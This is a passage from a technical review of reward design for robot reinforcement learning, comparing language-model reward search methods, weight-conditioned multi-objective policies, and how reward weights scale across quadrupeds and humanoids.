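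In one example from the paper, the first version of a reward for turning an object added the distance between the fingertips and the object, so any positive weight on that term rewarded the hand for moving away. The revised version replaced the term with an exponential that rises as the hand gets closer. It also narrowed the kernel of the rotation term and added a penalty on fast spinning, with a weight of −0.2.

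The new penalty also has an error. Above 0.5 rad/s it equals exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)), so it shrinks as the object spins faster. The weighted penalty is 0.2 just above the threshold but only 0.001 at 1.5 rad/s. If the object spun faster during training, the penalty's curve would fall, which would look like an improvement.

### Four choices that clearly helped

Many variations of Eureka followed, usually tested on different tasks and with different language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, compares such methods on a shared benchmark called BIRD. The benchmark implements 14 methods, and the paper tests six of them on 21 simulated tasks. Five of the six trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight, while the sixth, CARD, trained only four policies.

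REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards instead of only the best one, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest by more than the uncertainty in the results.

The BIRD team then tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, with five seeds per setting. Only four clearly helped:

- testing the version of the policy that earned the most of its own reward during training, instead of the last version
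- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by success at the task
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt

Neither feedback on individual reward terms, which is central to Eureka, nor advice on reward design in the prompt had a clear benefit. With 30 comparisons, chance alone could make one choice look helpful. The nine tasks involved only robot arms and simple simulated bodies, so per-term feedback might matter more for a humanoid with 20 competing terms.

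The team tried 24 configurations based on RDA, a method in which a vision-language model judges the policies from images. The final configuration, which combined simple choices, outranked RDA. A version that used the benchmark's own reward to rank candidates outranked all six published methods.

### Why later rounds add less

In BIRD, performance improved less with each additional round. The paper says this is likely because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly tune their coefficients without changing the structure much.

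The team also measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own reward, which the language model never saw. On this scale, 0 means two rewards have the same best policies. On the ten robot-arm tasks, random rewards scored about 0.65 and Eureka's about 0.2, and five rounds did not bring Eureka's rewards closer to the benchmark's. Across four methods and these ten tasks, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 cases and rose in 10.

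This is consistent with small adjustments, but it doesn't prove that only the coefficients changed. A reward can change considerably while staying the same distance from the benchmark's reward. That distance hardly predicted how well the policies performed.

Another test compared different ways of dividing 80 training runs into rounds. A single round of 80 rewards, with no feedback, had a success rate about one percentage point higher than five rounds of 16. Most of these tasks were easy enough to solve either way. With only 16 training runs, a single round did worst on three harder tasks: opening a drawer, inserting a peg and placing an object. Feedback therefore seems most useful when the task is hard and few training runs are available. With more runs, much of the gain may come from trying many rewards, as Dierkes and colleagues found with random weights.

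### What people saw in the high-scoring policies

Two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips for whether the robot completed its task and whether it moved naturally, without knowing which method had produced each clip. Their completion ratings had a rank correlation with the benchmark score of 0.78 on the robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 for assistive robots and 0.26 for humanoids.

This study is the source of the first section's finding that nine of 67 humanoid policies scored high but were unnatural. The team chose clips to cover a range of scores, so that share is not an estimate of how often the methods succeed.

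On one assistive task, a policy scored well for scratching a simulated patient's arm even though it once pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

There were only two raters, both of them authors, so these ratings may not represent other people's views. Their naturalness ratings had a correlation of 0.54 on the 17 clips that both rated. The humanoid result is less ambiguous, since 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. But the problem was not universal, as the raters found 11 clearly unnatural clips among the 75 across all tasks that showed a largely completed task.

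A vision-language model did not reliably replace the raters. For the highest-scoring policies, its average error against the benchmark score almost doubled, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Video doesn't show contact force, so the BIRD team recommends also giving such a judge the relevant measurements. DrEureka instead asks for smooth, stable motion when it prompts the language model to write the reward.

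### Are better weights enough?

If later rounds mostly adjust weights, a poor reward might need only better weights. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, using a racing game with a realistic car simulator. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards and the system trained policies on five of them. A person then commented on the best policy.

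In three of ten repeats, the final driver finished higher on average than GT Sophy, a superhuman driver trained with an expert-designed reward. The rewards often had similar terms, and all 200 that the researchers analysed covered progress, collisions and leaving the track. The prompt for later rounds discouraged adding terms or changing them substantially unless absolutely necessary, which favours changing the weights.

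Ma and colleagues used the best reward from the ten repeats as a reference. They took the final rewards of two poor repeats and adjusted the weights of each until its values along recorded drives were almost perfectly correlated with those of the reference. They then matched the overall scale, which matters because they used a version of SAC with a fixed bonus for randomness, and trained new drivers.

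The new weights fixed one of the two rewards. With the other, the driver placed higher but collided more often, and did not match the driver trained on the reference reward. This may be because collisions make up little of the recorded driving, so two rewards can penalize them differently and still be almost perfectly correlated.

Two rewards are too few to show how often new weights are enough. The method also needs a good reward to copy, so it can't find weights for a new task. But the failed case shows that the exact form of the terms can matter even when the weights make two rewards almost identical on recorded data.

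Sometimes the robot needs a different motion to imitate. *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using an AI agent on 19 tasks with four simulated robots. In a study with 57 participants, the average rating was 2.10 when the agent revised only the reward, 3.60 when it trained once on a reference motion it had generated, and 3.97 when it revised both the motion and the reward.

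Most of the improvement came from having a motion to imitate, and revising that motion added a smaller gain. In a high-stepping walk, for example, the first reference motion lifted two feet at once, and the robot's rear legs gave way. The agent replaced that motion with a gait that lifts one foot at a time. Raising the weight on the original motion would only have rewarded the robot more for a gait it could not sustain.

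### ARBO: an agent with access to every past trial

Eureka builds each new batch from the best reward of the previous round, so it loses most of the information from the other training runs. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li and colleagues examined one run of a method that keeps a tree of past rewards and found that 79% of the rewards still never appeared in a later prompt.

Their own method, ARBO, saves every reward with its score, per-term curves and any error messages. The language model is an agent that can search these files. Before writing a new batch of rewards, it typically checks the scores, looks at the curves of the best reward and reads the error message of a failed one. It also keeps short notes on likely problems and what to try next. The agent can't alter the recorded results or start a training run itself.

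The agent follows a fixed schedule. It proposes new designs in the first five rounds and then tries to improve the best reward. After 20 rounds without improvement, it proposes new designs again for up to five rounds.

Li and colleagues tested ARBO on simulated ANYmal-D and Cassie robots that had to follow commanded speeds on flat and rough ground. ARBO and five other language-model methods each had 72 candidate rewards per task. ARBO was ahead from early on, but by the end the other methods had achieved most of the same improvement. The gap was larger on ten tasks for two robot hands, with 128 candidates, where ARBO's average success rate was 91.8%, compared with 79.2% for Eureka, the next best.

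The walking score counted only tracking errors and falls, so a shaky gait with high torque could score well. The results therefore don't show whether the policies would suit a physical robot. The searches also trained each candidate with only one random seed.

The saved results seem to help, since removing them reduced performance more than removing the agent's notes did on all four tasks tested, including Cassie on flat ground. The method also needs a capable language model, and one of the five tested gave almost no improvement. ARBO used about 177,000 input tokens per candidate on the robot-hand tasks, compared with about 3,900 for Eureka. Training still takes most of ARBO's time. Each candidate took 67 to 114 minutes on the walking tasks, so 72 candidates would take 80 to 137 hours one after another.

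### Separating the terms from the weights

Language models may be worse at finding a good number for a reward term than at writing a sensible term. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, report that Eureka's results became worse during the search in 23% of cases on one benchmark. In three quarters of those cases, the language model had changed only the numbers. On a humanoid task, it kept cycling through the same few settings.

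In URDP, a language model writes the reward terms and Bayesian optimization chooses their weights. Once the terms are fixed, the search is again over a list of numbers, which a statistical model can handle more easily than whole programs. URDP sets the number of weight trials according to how much the language model's proposals vary, and runs fewer on terms the model keeps suggesting.

Across three benchmarks, URDP needed an average of 32 to 58 training runs to reach its best reward, while Eureka needed 69 to 99. With the same number of training runs, performance was worse when a language model chose the weights than when Bayesian optimization did. These experiments used a December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3, so a current model might narrow the gap.

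Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *R⋆*, fit the weights without training a policy for every change. The language model writes several small programs, called critics, that compare short segments of recorded behaviour. The critics vote on which segment is better, and the method keeps the comparisons on which they largely agree. It then adjusts the numbers in the reward to match these preferences, using the formula

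P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

where R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two segments.

Suppose segment A has a tracking total of 8 and an effort total of 1,000, and segment B has 9 and 3,000. With an effort weight of 0.0002, the total rewards are 7.8 and 8.4, so the formula gives A a 35% chance of being better. If the critics prefer A, the fit raises the effort weight. At 0.001, the total rewards are 7 and 6, and A's chance rises to 73%.

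These adjustments take little compute because they reuse recorded behaviour, but the weights can only be as good as the critics. If none of the critics checks for foot impacts, the comparisons won't favour softer steps. A new policy may also behave in ways that the recordings don't contain. The earlier *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) therefore updates the weights repeatedly during training, and compares the effect to a curriculum.

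R⋆ outperformed its baselines in its own experiments, but later comparisons are less favourable. In BIRD, it showed no consistent advantage over most of the other methods. ARBO tested a reimplementation of R⋆ on robot-hand tasks, because the original code was not available, and it averaged 64.0%, below Eureka.

*ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has the language model set the weights separately from writing the reward terms. The model first writes and checks one term for each of the user's requirements. It then proposes five sets of weights that bring the terms to a similar scale. After each round of training, the model summarizes the results under a separate prompt, then chooses which weights to raise, lower or fine-tune.

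In a simulated task with mobile vehicles, the researchers made the energy weight 500 times too large. The method needed an average of 5.2 rounds to meet the requirements again, equivalent to changing the weight by a factor of about 3.3 per round. It needed 6.4 rounds without the summaries and 8.6 with a smaller language model. A method similar to Eureka tended to make small changes and raise other weights instead of lowering the energy penalty.

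This error is easy to diagnose because one penalty dominates everything else. Each average also comes from only five searches. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a legged robot with several slightly wrong weights.

### Training budgets compared with numerical search

| Method | What it chooses | Training runs per search |
|---|---|---|
| URDP | Terms and weights | 32 to 58 on average |
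| BIRD's standard setup | Terms and weights | 40 |
| ARBO on walking robots | Terms and weights | 72 |
| Eureka | Terms and weights | 80 |
| DEHB | Weights and algorithm settings | Equivalent to 80 with SAC, 133 with PPO |
| AutoRL for navigation | Weights, then network sizes | 1,000 |

The language-model methods use fewer training runs than most of the numerical searches, even though they also write the reward terms. One likely reason is that a language model starts with useful knowledge about rewards, while DEHB and AutoRL start with random weights. Some of that knowledge may come from the benchmarks. The BIRD paper acknowledges that its models' training data may have included information about these public tasks.

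The searches also gathered different amounts of evidence about each reward. Dierkes and colleagues averaged three seeds for each candidate in their DEHB searches, while BIRD and ARBO trained one policy per reward. Training three policies for each of BIRD's 40 rewards would take 120 runs, close to DEHB's budget with PPO.

BIRD and ARBO compare language-model methods only with other language-model methods, so neither shows whether a numerical search would find better weights for the same terms. URDP tests this more directly, and in its test the numerical search did better.

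The time a search needs depends mostly on how long each policy takes to train. A BIRD search on a humanoid task took about 24 hours of processor time on one graphics processor. For a policy that takes 10 hours to train, 40 runs would take 17 days and 72 would take 30 days. Stopping early could save much of that time when later rounds add little, but *R²E* (2026) lists when to stop as an unresolved question.

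## Policies that take the weights as an input

Most of the searches in the last two sections train a new policy for every set of weights they try. A designer can instead train one policy that receives the weights as an input, alongside the sensor readings, and change the weights after training. This approach comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps several rewards separate instead of adding them up in advance.

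Training usually works like this:

1. At the start of each attempt, the program draws a random weight vector. No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1.
2. The policy receives this vector at every time step until the attempt ends.
3. The simulator returns a separate reward for each term or group of terms.
4. The critic predicts a separate return for each of them.
5. For each action, the program works out how much better or worse each return was than predicted. Researchers call these differences advantages. The program multiplies them by the attempt's weights, adds them up and uses the sum to update the policy.
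6. After training, a person or another program sets the weights.

Suppose an action has an advantage of +0.6 for tracking and −0.4 for smoothness. With a weight of 0.8 on tracking and 0.2 on smoothness, the weighted sum is +0.40, so training makes the action more likely. Swapping the weights changes the sum to −0.20, so training makes the action less likely. The policy can learn both responses because the weights are part of its input.

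### AMOR: seven weights for imitating motions

*AMOR*, the motion-imitation method whose policy takes five days to train, divides its reward terms into seven groups. Six measure how closely the character matches a reference motion in its upper-body joints, leg joints, ankles, hand and foot poses, body orientation, and velocities. The seventh measures smoothness.

The designers still set 13 scales by hand before training, guided by an earlier controller with fixed weights. These scales differ greatly between characters. The scale for squared changes in command is 0.00001 for a simulated humanoid and 1.5 for a two-legged robot, 150,000 times larger. The seven inputs only adjust the balance around these scales.

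The policy and the critic each have four layers of 1,024 units. Training ran 8,192 simulated characters at once on a single graphics processor. PPO with equal, fixed weights learned faster and finished with a somewhat higher total reward. The designers attribute this to the harder task faced by the policy that takes the weights as an input, which must learn every weighting at once.

They then tuned the weights on the physical robot. During a dance with equal weights, the robot's leg joints jittered much more than in simulation, and raising the smoothness weight reduced the jitter. A double pirouette needed weights that changed during the motion, with a high weight on velocity at first to build up enough spin and a higher weight on smoothness at the end to come out of the turn. The earlier fixed-weight controller could not perform this motion.

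A second policy can also choose the weights from moment to moment. Its reward comes from a network trained to distinguish simulated from recorded motion. On the simulated humanoid, it reduced the average joint error from 10.02 degrees with equal weights to 9.55 degrees. But equal weights are an easy baseline, and a well-chosen constant set might have done as well.

### The Pareto front

One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates, so moving from one of them to improve one objective always makes another worse. For example, if a robot can walk faster without using more energy, its current gait is not on the front.

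In practice, researchers can only compare the policies they have trained. *AMOR* tested 8,192 random weightings on each of three motions, and none dominated another. This shows that the weights produce trade-offs, but other policies could still be better. The PPO policy had a higher total at equal weights, so it beat *AMOR* on at least one objective.

The older approach trains a set of separate policies. PGMORL, the method Xu, Tian and colleagues (2020) present in *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control*, starts with several policies, each trained on a different weighting. It predicts how much each policy would improve under various weightings, then continues training the most promising pairs of policy and weighting. It keeps every policy that no other policy dominates.

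Xu and colleagues found that the resulting networks fell into distinct families. Averaging the parameters of two neighbouring networks worked within a family, but they concluded that a single continuous family could not represent the whole Pareto front well. A policy that takes the weights as an input avoids this averaging because only its input changes. But if the best gait switches abruptly at some weighting, one network still has to learn both gaits and the switch between them.

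### Outcomes that no weighting selects

Suppose a robot can achieve three outcomes on two objectives: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). If the first objective has weight *w* and the second has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.4. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so the third outcome never has the highest total. But neither of the others dominates it, and a designer might well prefer it to an outcome in which the robot fails completely at one objective.

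This can easily happen with exponential terms. Suppose a humanoid is commanded to walk at 1 m/s while a person holds it back, and yielding fully would mean standing still. One term rewards following the command and the other rewards yielding, both with a kernel width of 0.5 m/s. Walking at full speed scores (1, 0.02), standing still scores (0.02, 1) and walking at half speed scores (0.37, 0.37). At equal weights, walking at full speed and standing still each average 0.51, while walking at half speed averages 0.37.

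With a kernel width of 1 m/s, the extremes average 0.68 and half speed averages 0.78, so half speed is now the best choice when the weights are equal. If the robot jumps from one extreme to the other as the weights change, the designer may therefore need to widen the kernels.

In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance*, Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a Booster T1 humanoid with two reward terms whose weights were adjustable, one for following commands and one for yielding to force. In simulation, the robot's speed changed smoothly with the weights, so a user could choose a compromise between the two. With all the adjustable weight on yielding, a person could lead the physical robot with a pull of about 10 newtons, compared with more than 25 for a policy trained only to follow commands.

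Weighted sums miss little if the robot can choose at random between the two extremes. In the first example, choosing each extreme half the time gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives. But each attempt still follows only one extreme, so half the time the robot would ignore a person trying to lead it by the hand.

Other formulas can select the compromise. Chebyshev scalarization, for example, chooses the outcome whose largest weighted shortfall from the ideal is smallest. With equal weights and an ideal of (1, 1), the largest weighted shortfalls are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, so it chooses the third outcome. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested this formula in a simple simulated treasure hunt. The formula found solutions that weighted sums missed, but lost some of them during learning.

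Nonlinear formulas such as the largest shortfall are difficult to combine with PPO. A weighted sum of returns is also the return of a weighted sum of rewards, so the program can score each time step separately, but the largest shortfall depends on the whole attempt. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several methods of using nonlinear formulas with PPO that failed. In one, the learning signal varied so much that PPO's limits on each update could not control it.

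### One policy on a quadruped

Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026), in *PROMO*, trained a Unitree Go2 with adjustable weights for tracking, stability and efficiency. Each weight ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 during training, so the ratio between any two could vary by a factor of 64. They then ran the same recorded commands on the physical robot five times at each of four weight settings. The three specialized settings each set one weight to 0.8 and the others to 0.1.

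| Setting | Position error | Energy per metre | Largest tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.53 m | 125 J | 0.20 rad |
| Tracking | 0.41 m | 170 J | 0.28 rad |
| Stability | 0.54 m | 132 J | 0.16 rad |
| Efficiency | 0.62 m | 102 J | 0.19 rad |

Each setting did best on its own measure. The tracking setting reduced the position error by 24% but used 36% more energy.

The settings were less predictable when a person steered with a joystick. At high speed, the position error was 0.92 metres with the stability setting and 1.19 metres with the tracking setting. At low speed, the robot barely tilted with the stability setting, but its velocity error was 2.2 m/s, compared with 0.33 m/s with the balanced setting. Even when the groups have clear names, a user therefore has to test a weighting under the conditions the robot will work in.

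### Which weights to keep fixed

Mousa and colleagues left three terms out of the adjustable weights: time with feet in the air, even use of all four feet, and joint posture. They reasoned that the robot needs these terms to walk at all, so an operator has no reason to trade them away. They compared this choice with three alternatives in simulation.

| Treatment of the three terms | Falls | Match between weights and results |
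|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 6.0% | 0.74 |
| Removed | 13.1% | 0.64 |
| Distributed among the three groups | 16.5% | 0.70 |
| Fourth adjustable group | 21.8% | 0.45 |

The last column is the average rank correlation between each group's weight and its return. Making the three terms a fourth group more than tripled the falls and made the effects of the other weights less predictable.

Removing the terms gave the best hypervolume, a common measure of how much of the range of possible outcomes a set of policies covers. But the robot could not walk properly when the efficiency weight was high, so a set of policies can cover a broad range of trade-offs and still include unusable ones.

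*PCHC* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar separation for a Unitree G1 humanoid. The rewards for the basic task keep their full weight, and the user adjusts only the weights of two other objectives. In simulated recovery from a fall, those objectives were to save energy and to withstand pushes. With all the adjustable weight on saving energy, the robot used 463 joules on average and stayed up after 62% of strong pushes. With all of it on withstanding pushes, the robot used 666 joules and stayed up after 97%.

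### Separate critics and mismatched scales

Predicting each group's return separately can help even when the weights never change. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025) uses separate critics for the task, style, regularization and staying upright once standing, because a policy trained with a single critic had trouble learning to stand up. *Embrace Collisions* (2025) reports that separate critics made a humanoid learn faster and move more smoothly.

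In *Critic Architecture Matters*, Yardımcı (2026) compared one critic with two on a G1, but the two runs also differed in their update rule, curriculum and reward weights. Yardımcı therefore concludes that the experiment can't isolate the effect of using two critics instead of one.

Separate advantages also let the program correct for mismatched scales. If tracking advantages are typically around 2 and energy advantages around 0.01, tracking influences the policy about 200 times as much at equal weights. Li and colleagues divide each group's advantages by their standard deviation before adding them, which gives both groups a similar influence almost regardless of their original scales.

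Splitting the reward terms into groups, normalizing each group and adding the groups equally leaves fewer numbers to tune. With a 20-term reward split into four groups, the number of ratios to set falls from 19 to 16. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) reports that using separate critics for walking, arm movement and foot contacts, with no weights between the groups, greatly reduced tuning.

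But normalization can also amplify noise. If a robot has almost stopped slipping, most of the remaining variation in its slip advantages may be random, and dividing by a small standard deviation gives that variation as much influence as the variation in tracking advantages. The relative weight of the groups also shifts during training, as it does when a program divides reward terms by a running statistic.

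Giving every reward term equal influence isn't always desirable. Mousa and colleagues kept the original scales because the tracking term is what gets the robot to walk. When they made the stability and efficiency terms two to five times larger relative to tracking, the gait worsened. *AMOR* normalizes the advantages only after adding them up, so it still depends on its hand-set scales.

### The cost of learning every weighting

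Part of a shared policy's training goes to weightings that nobody would use. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026) trained a Go2 to carry two loose boxes on its back. Their policy takes one weight for locomotion and a second for keeping the boxes in place. When the second weight was below 0.4, the robot often dropped the boxes, which ended the test early and lowered its scores on both objectives. The weights were drawn uniformly during training, so about 40% of the training attempts used weightings in this range.

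Namura and colleagues used eight graphics processors to train a policy that covered the range of weights, instead of the four they used for a fixed-weight policy. They also trained four fixed-weight policies, whose results lay close to part of the shared policy's front. In this case, the shared policy took half as much computing as the four separate ones combined and covered more trade-offs.

Sharing one policy across weightings doesn't always reduce performance. Li and colleagues' shared policy did about as well as policies trained for particular weightings. Mousa and colleagues' shared policy beat separately trained specialists on tracking and efficiency but not on stability. The efficiency specialist learned slowly because a reward for saving effort does little to encourage walking. The shared policy could learn to walk under other weightings, though it also had separate value estimates,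 which the specialists lacked.

These quadrupeds and humanoids had only two or three adjustable groups. The number of possible weightings grows quickly with more groups, as the next table shows for weights in steps of 0.1. The last column gives the chance that a uniformly drawn weight vector puts more than half the total weight on one particular group.

| Groups | Weightings in steps of 0.1 | Chance that a given group gets over half |
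|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 50% |
| 3 | 66 | 25% |
| 7 | 8,008 | 1.6% |
| 20 | about 20 million | 0.0002% |

With seven reward groups, as in *AMOR*, the policy rarely trains on weightings that give any one group a clear priority, and with 20 groups it almost never does. A designer can sample such extreme weightings more often, but the policy then trains less on balanced ones.

Someone still has to choose the weights that the policy takes as input. Namura and colleagues trained a second network to do this every 0.08 seconds, without sensors that detect the boxes. In one example with a slope, it set the box weight to about 0.95 while the robot stood still, 0.5 to 0.7 on flat ground, 0.8 going up and 0.9 going down. But the designers still had to decide how much speed was worth compared with steady boxes, because this second network learned from a reward with fixed weights, such as 1.5 for forward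 and sideways speed and 2.0 for keeping each box centred.

The physical robot succeeded in 68 of 80 trials, compared with 54 of 80 for a fixed-weight policy. Some of the difference may come from the extra computing used to train the shared policy. In simulation, the shared policy succeeded in 69.9% of attempts when the second network chose its weights. Picking the best constant weights afterwards for each terrain and number of boxes would have given 73.8%. The second network did not beat well-chosen constant weights, but it avoided a separate search for them in each condition.

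## Why weights from one robot rarely suit another

A team that switches to a new robot often starts with the old robot's weights and has to find out which still work. Comparing different teams' weight tables is a poor way to learn how weights depend on the robot, because the teams' simulators, algorithms and preferences also differ. Papers that train several robots with one method allow a better comparison.

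### Seven robots in one paper

Sabatini and colleagues use one set of weights for the small quadrupeds A1, Go1 and Go2, a second for two versions of the larger ANYmal, and a separate set for each of two humanoids. The table lists the main differences.

| Term | A1, Go1, Go2 | ANYmal B and D | H1 | G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal speed | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Turning speed | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
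| Squared joint torque | −0.0002 | −0.00001 | none | −0.00000015 |
| Squared joint acceleration | −0.00000025 | −0.00000025 | −0.000000125 | −0.000000125 |
| Squared change of command | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Squared vertical speed | −2.0 | −2.0 | none | none |
| Feet sliding | none | none | −0.25 | −0.1 |
| Falling | none | none | −200 | −200 |

The torque weight is about 1,300 times smaller for the G1 than for the A1. Both penalties use the same formula, but the G1's covers only the hips, knees and ankles. If the G1's 12 leg joints each exert 30 newton-metres, the penalty is 0.0016 per step, compared with a reward of 3.0 for perfect tracking. That penalty is negligible, and the other humanoid, the H1, has none, so the factor of 1,300 is a poor guide to how much torque a humanoid should use.

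The weights on changes of command are easier to explain. The term sums the squared changes across all joints, and the quadrupeds have 12 joints, the H1 has 19 and the G1 has 37. If every command changes by the same amount, halving the quadrupeds' weight gives the G1 a penalty 54% larger than theirs and the H1 one 21% smaller. The weights on time feet spend in the air (0.01 for the A1 and 0.25 for the humanoids) are not comparable, because the program calculates that term differently for two-legged and four-legged robots.

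### How the terms change with size

Some of these differences follow from mechanics. The torque at a joint is a force times a lever arm. The legs carry the robot's weight, so the force scales with its mass *m*, and the lever arm is some fraction of the leg length *L*. For robots of similar build and posture, torque therefore grows roughly as *mL*.

A 12-kilogram robot with 0.40-metre legs is about the size of an A1, and a 32-kilogram robot with 0.55-metre legs is about the size of the ANYmal that Hwangbo and colleagues trained. The torque is larger on the second robot by a factor of (32/12) × (0.55/0.40), or about 3.7, and the squared torque by a factor of about 13.

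Speeds and accelerations also depend on how long a step takes. A leg swings somewhat like a pendulum, so its natural time scale is √(*L*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. That time scale is 0.20 seconds for the smaller robot and 0.24 seconds for the larger one. If both swing their legs through the same angles, joint speed is proportional to √(*g*/*L*) and joint acceleration to *g*/*L*, so the larger robot's joints move more slowly.

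| Term | Proportional to | Larger robot's penalty at the same weight |
|---|---|---|
| Squared joint torque | *m*²*L*² | 13.4 times as large |
| Mechanical power | *m*√*L* | 3.1 times |
| Squared height error | *L*² | 1.9 times |
| Squared vertical speed | *L* | 1.4 times |
| Squared joint speed | 1/*L* | 0.73 times |
| Squared joint acceleration | 1/*L*² | 0.53 times |

These figures apply when the larger robot walks 17% faster, the equivalent speed for its longer legs. If both robots walk at the same speed in metres per second, the last two factors fall to 0.53 and 0.28.

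Torque is the term most likely to cause trouble. In the worked quadruped step earlier, 10 newton-metres in each joint gave the A1 a penalty of 0.24. The equivalent effort on the larger robot is 37 newton-metres, and with the A1's torque weight the penalty would be 3.2, which is more than the 2.25 an A1 receives for perfect tracking. In gentler walking, with 3 newton-metres on the small robot and 11 on the large one, the penalties are only 0.02 and 0.29. A copied torque weight might therefore be tolerable for a trained gait but too large for the strenuous, clumsy steps earlier in training.

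Conversely, if the A1 used the ANYmal's weight, 10 newton-metres in every joint would reduce its reward by only 0.012, so the penalty would do little to limit torque.

### Do published weights follow the scaling?

Sabatini and colleagues' torque weight, relative to their weight on horizontal speed, is 13 times smaller for the ANYmals than for the A1. That is almost exactly the predicted ratio, but the match is partly luck. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) lists the default flat-ground weights in the simulation framework Isaac Lab, for which the ratio is only about 5. Those default reward weights are also identical for the 33-kilogram ANYmal B and the 45-kilogram ANYmal C.

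The same list includes the Unitree B2, which weighs about 70 kilograms. If robots have the same proportions, leg length grows as the cube root of mass *m*, so squared torque grows as *m*^(8/3). From the A1 to the B2, that is a factor of about 100. The B2's default torque weight, relative to its speed-tracking weight, is smaller than the A1's, as the formula predicts, but only by a factor of 6.7.

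The acceleration weight is the same for all seven ANYmal and Unitree quadrupeds on the list, although the formula gives larger robots a higher weight. This probably matters little, because the acceleration penalty was only 0.03 in the worked step, and halving or doubling it would hardly change the total.

The formula also doesn't explain the G1's tiny torque weight. The G1 weighs about 32 kilograms and has 0.6-metre legs, so its squared torques should be about 16 times the A1's. It also walks on two legs instead of four, which roughly doubles the load on each leg and so quadruples the squared torques again. Together these differences justify a torque weight about 64 times smaller than the A1's, but the published weight is almost 900 times smaller relative to the speed-tracking weight.

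### Terms that only some robots need

*Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (Heyrman, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains an ANYmal D to copy a dog's movements and two humanoids, the H1 and the Fourier N1, to copy people. The next table omits the signs, and all rows except the first are penalties.

| Weight | ANYmal D | H1 | N1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tracking terms added together | 11.5 | 41 | 103 |
| Squared joint torque | 0.00003 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
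| Squared joint acceleration | 0.0000004 | 0.0000002 | 0.00001 |
| Squared change of command | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Feet sliding | none | 0.5 | 5 |
| Exceeding joint limits | none | none | 2 |

Rescaling the weights for the quadruped ANYmal could not have produced the humanoids' rewards, which contain terms for foot angle, the distance between the feet, sliding and time in the air that ANYmal's reward lacks. Heyrman and colleagues added such terms because the humanoids kept their balance by sliding their feet or standing with their legs wide apart, which spoiled the imitation. They also split velocity tracking into separate terms for three directions, and joint tracking into separate terms for the upper and lower body, to help the humanoids learn their first steps.

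The two humanoids' weights differ almost as much from each other. Relative to the sum of the tracking weights, the N1's torque penalty is 40 times heavier than the H1's and its acceleration penalty 20 times heavier, but its penalty on changes in command is 250 times lighter. A difference in body size would not shift two smoothness penalties so far in opposite directions.

Some of the difference may come from how the policies were used. The team ran its policies on a physical N1 but tested the H1 only in simulation, and the N1's extra penalties on sliding and joint limits would suit a physical robot, which can be damaged.

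The sum of tracking weights is also a rough measure, because the kernels differ between robots. At a forward-speed error of 0.1 m/s, the H1 receives 14% of the maximum forward-speed tracking reward and the N1 receives 82%. Heyrman and colleagues list the amount of reward tuning needed for each platform as a limitation of their method.

### Differences that mass and leg length miss

Two robots of the same size can still need different weights, partly because they may stand in different postures. If a robot stands with its thighs tilted 45 degrees from vertical and its feet below its hips, the lever arm at the knee is about twice as long as at 20 degrees. For the same mass, the squared knee torque is then more than four times as large.

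The same penalty on joint torque can correspond to different amounts of motor heating, depending on the gearing. Doubling the gear ratio halves the torque a motor needs to produce a given joint torque, which cuts the heat from that motor's windings to about a quarter. Motor delays also don't shrink with the body. A delay of 20 milliseconds is 10% of the natural time scale for 0.40-metre legs but 20% for 0.10-metre legs, so a small robot may need more smoothing than the formula suggests.

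How a program converts commands into joint angles can matter just as much. In *One Policy to Run Them All*, Bohlinger, Czechmanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a single policy for 16 simulated robots. The program multiplies each command by a constant to get the change in joint angle, using 0.25 for the A1 and 0.75 for the H1. Moving a joint's target by 0.1 radians therefore takes a change of 0.4 in the A1's command but only 0.13 in the H1's. Both robots have a weight of 0.01 on squared changes of command, so the penalty for the same adjustment is nine times as large for the A1. The control rate has a similar effect.

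A designer can remove some of these differences by making the terms dimensionless. Dividing torque by *mgL* before squaring it corrects for mass and leg length, and averaging over joints corrects for their number. Sabatini and colleagues' weights differ by a factor of 20 between the two robots in the scaling example, but with torque in units of *mgL* they become 0.44 for the smaller robot and 0.30 for the larger one. The converted weights are a sensible starting point for a new robot, but the designer still has to check posture, motors and command scale.

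### How far robots can share weights

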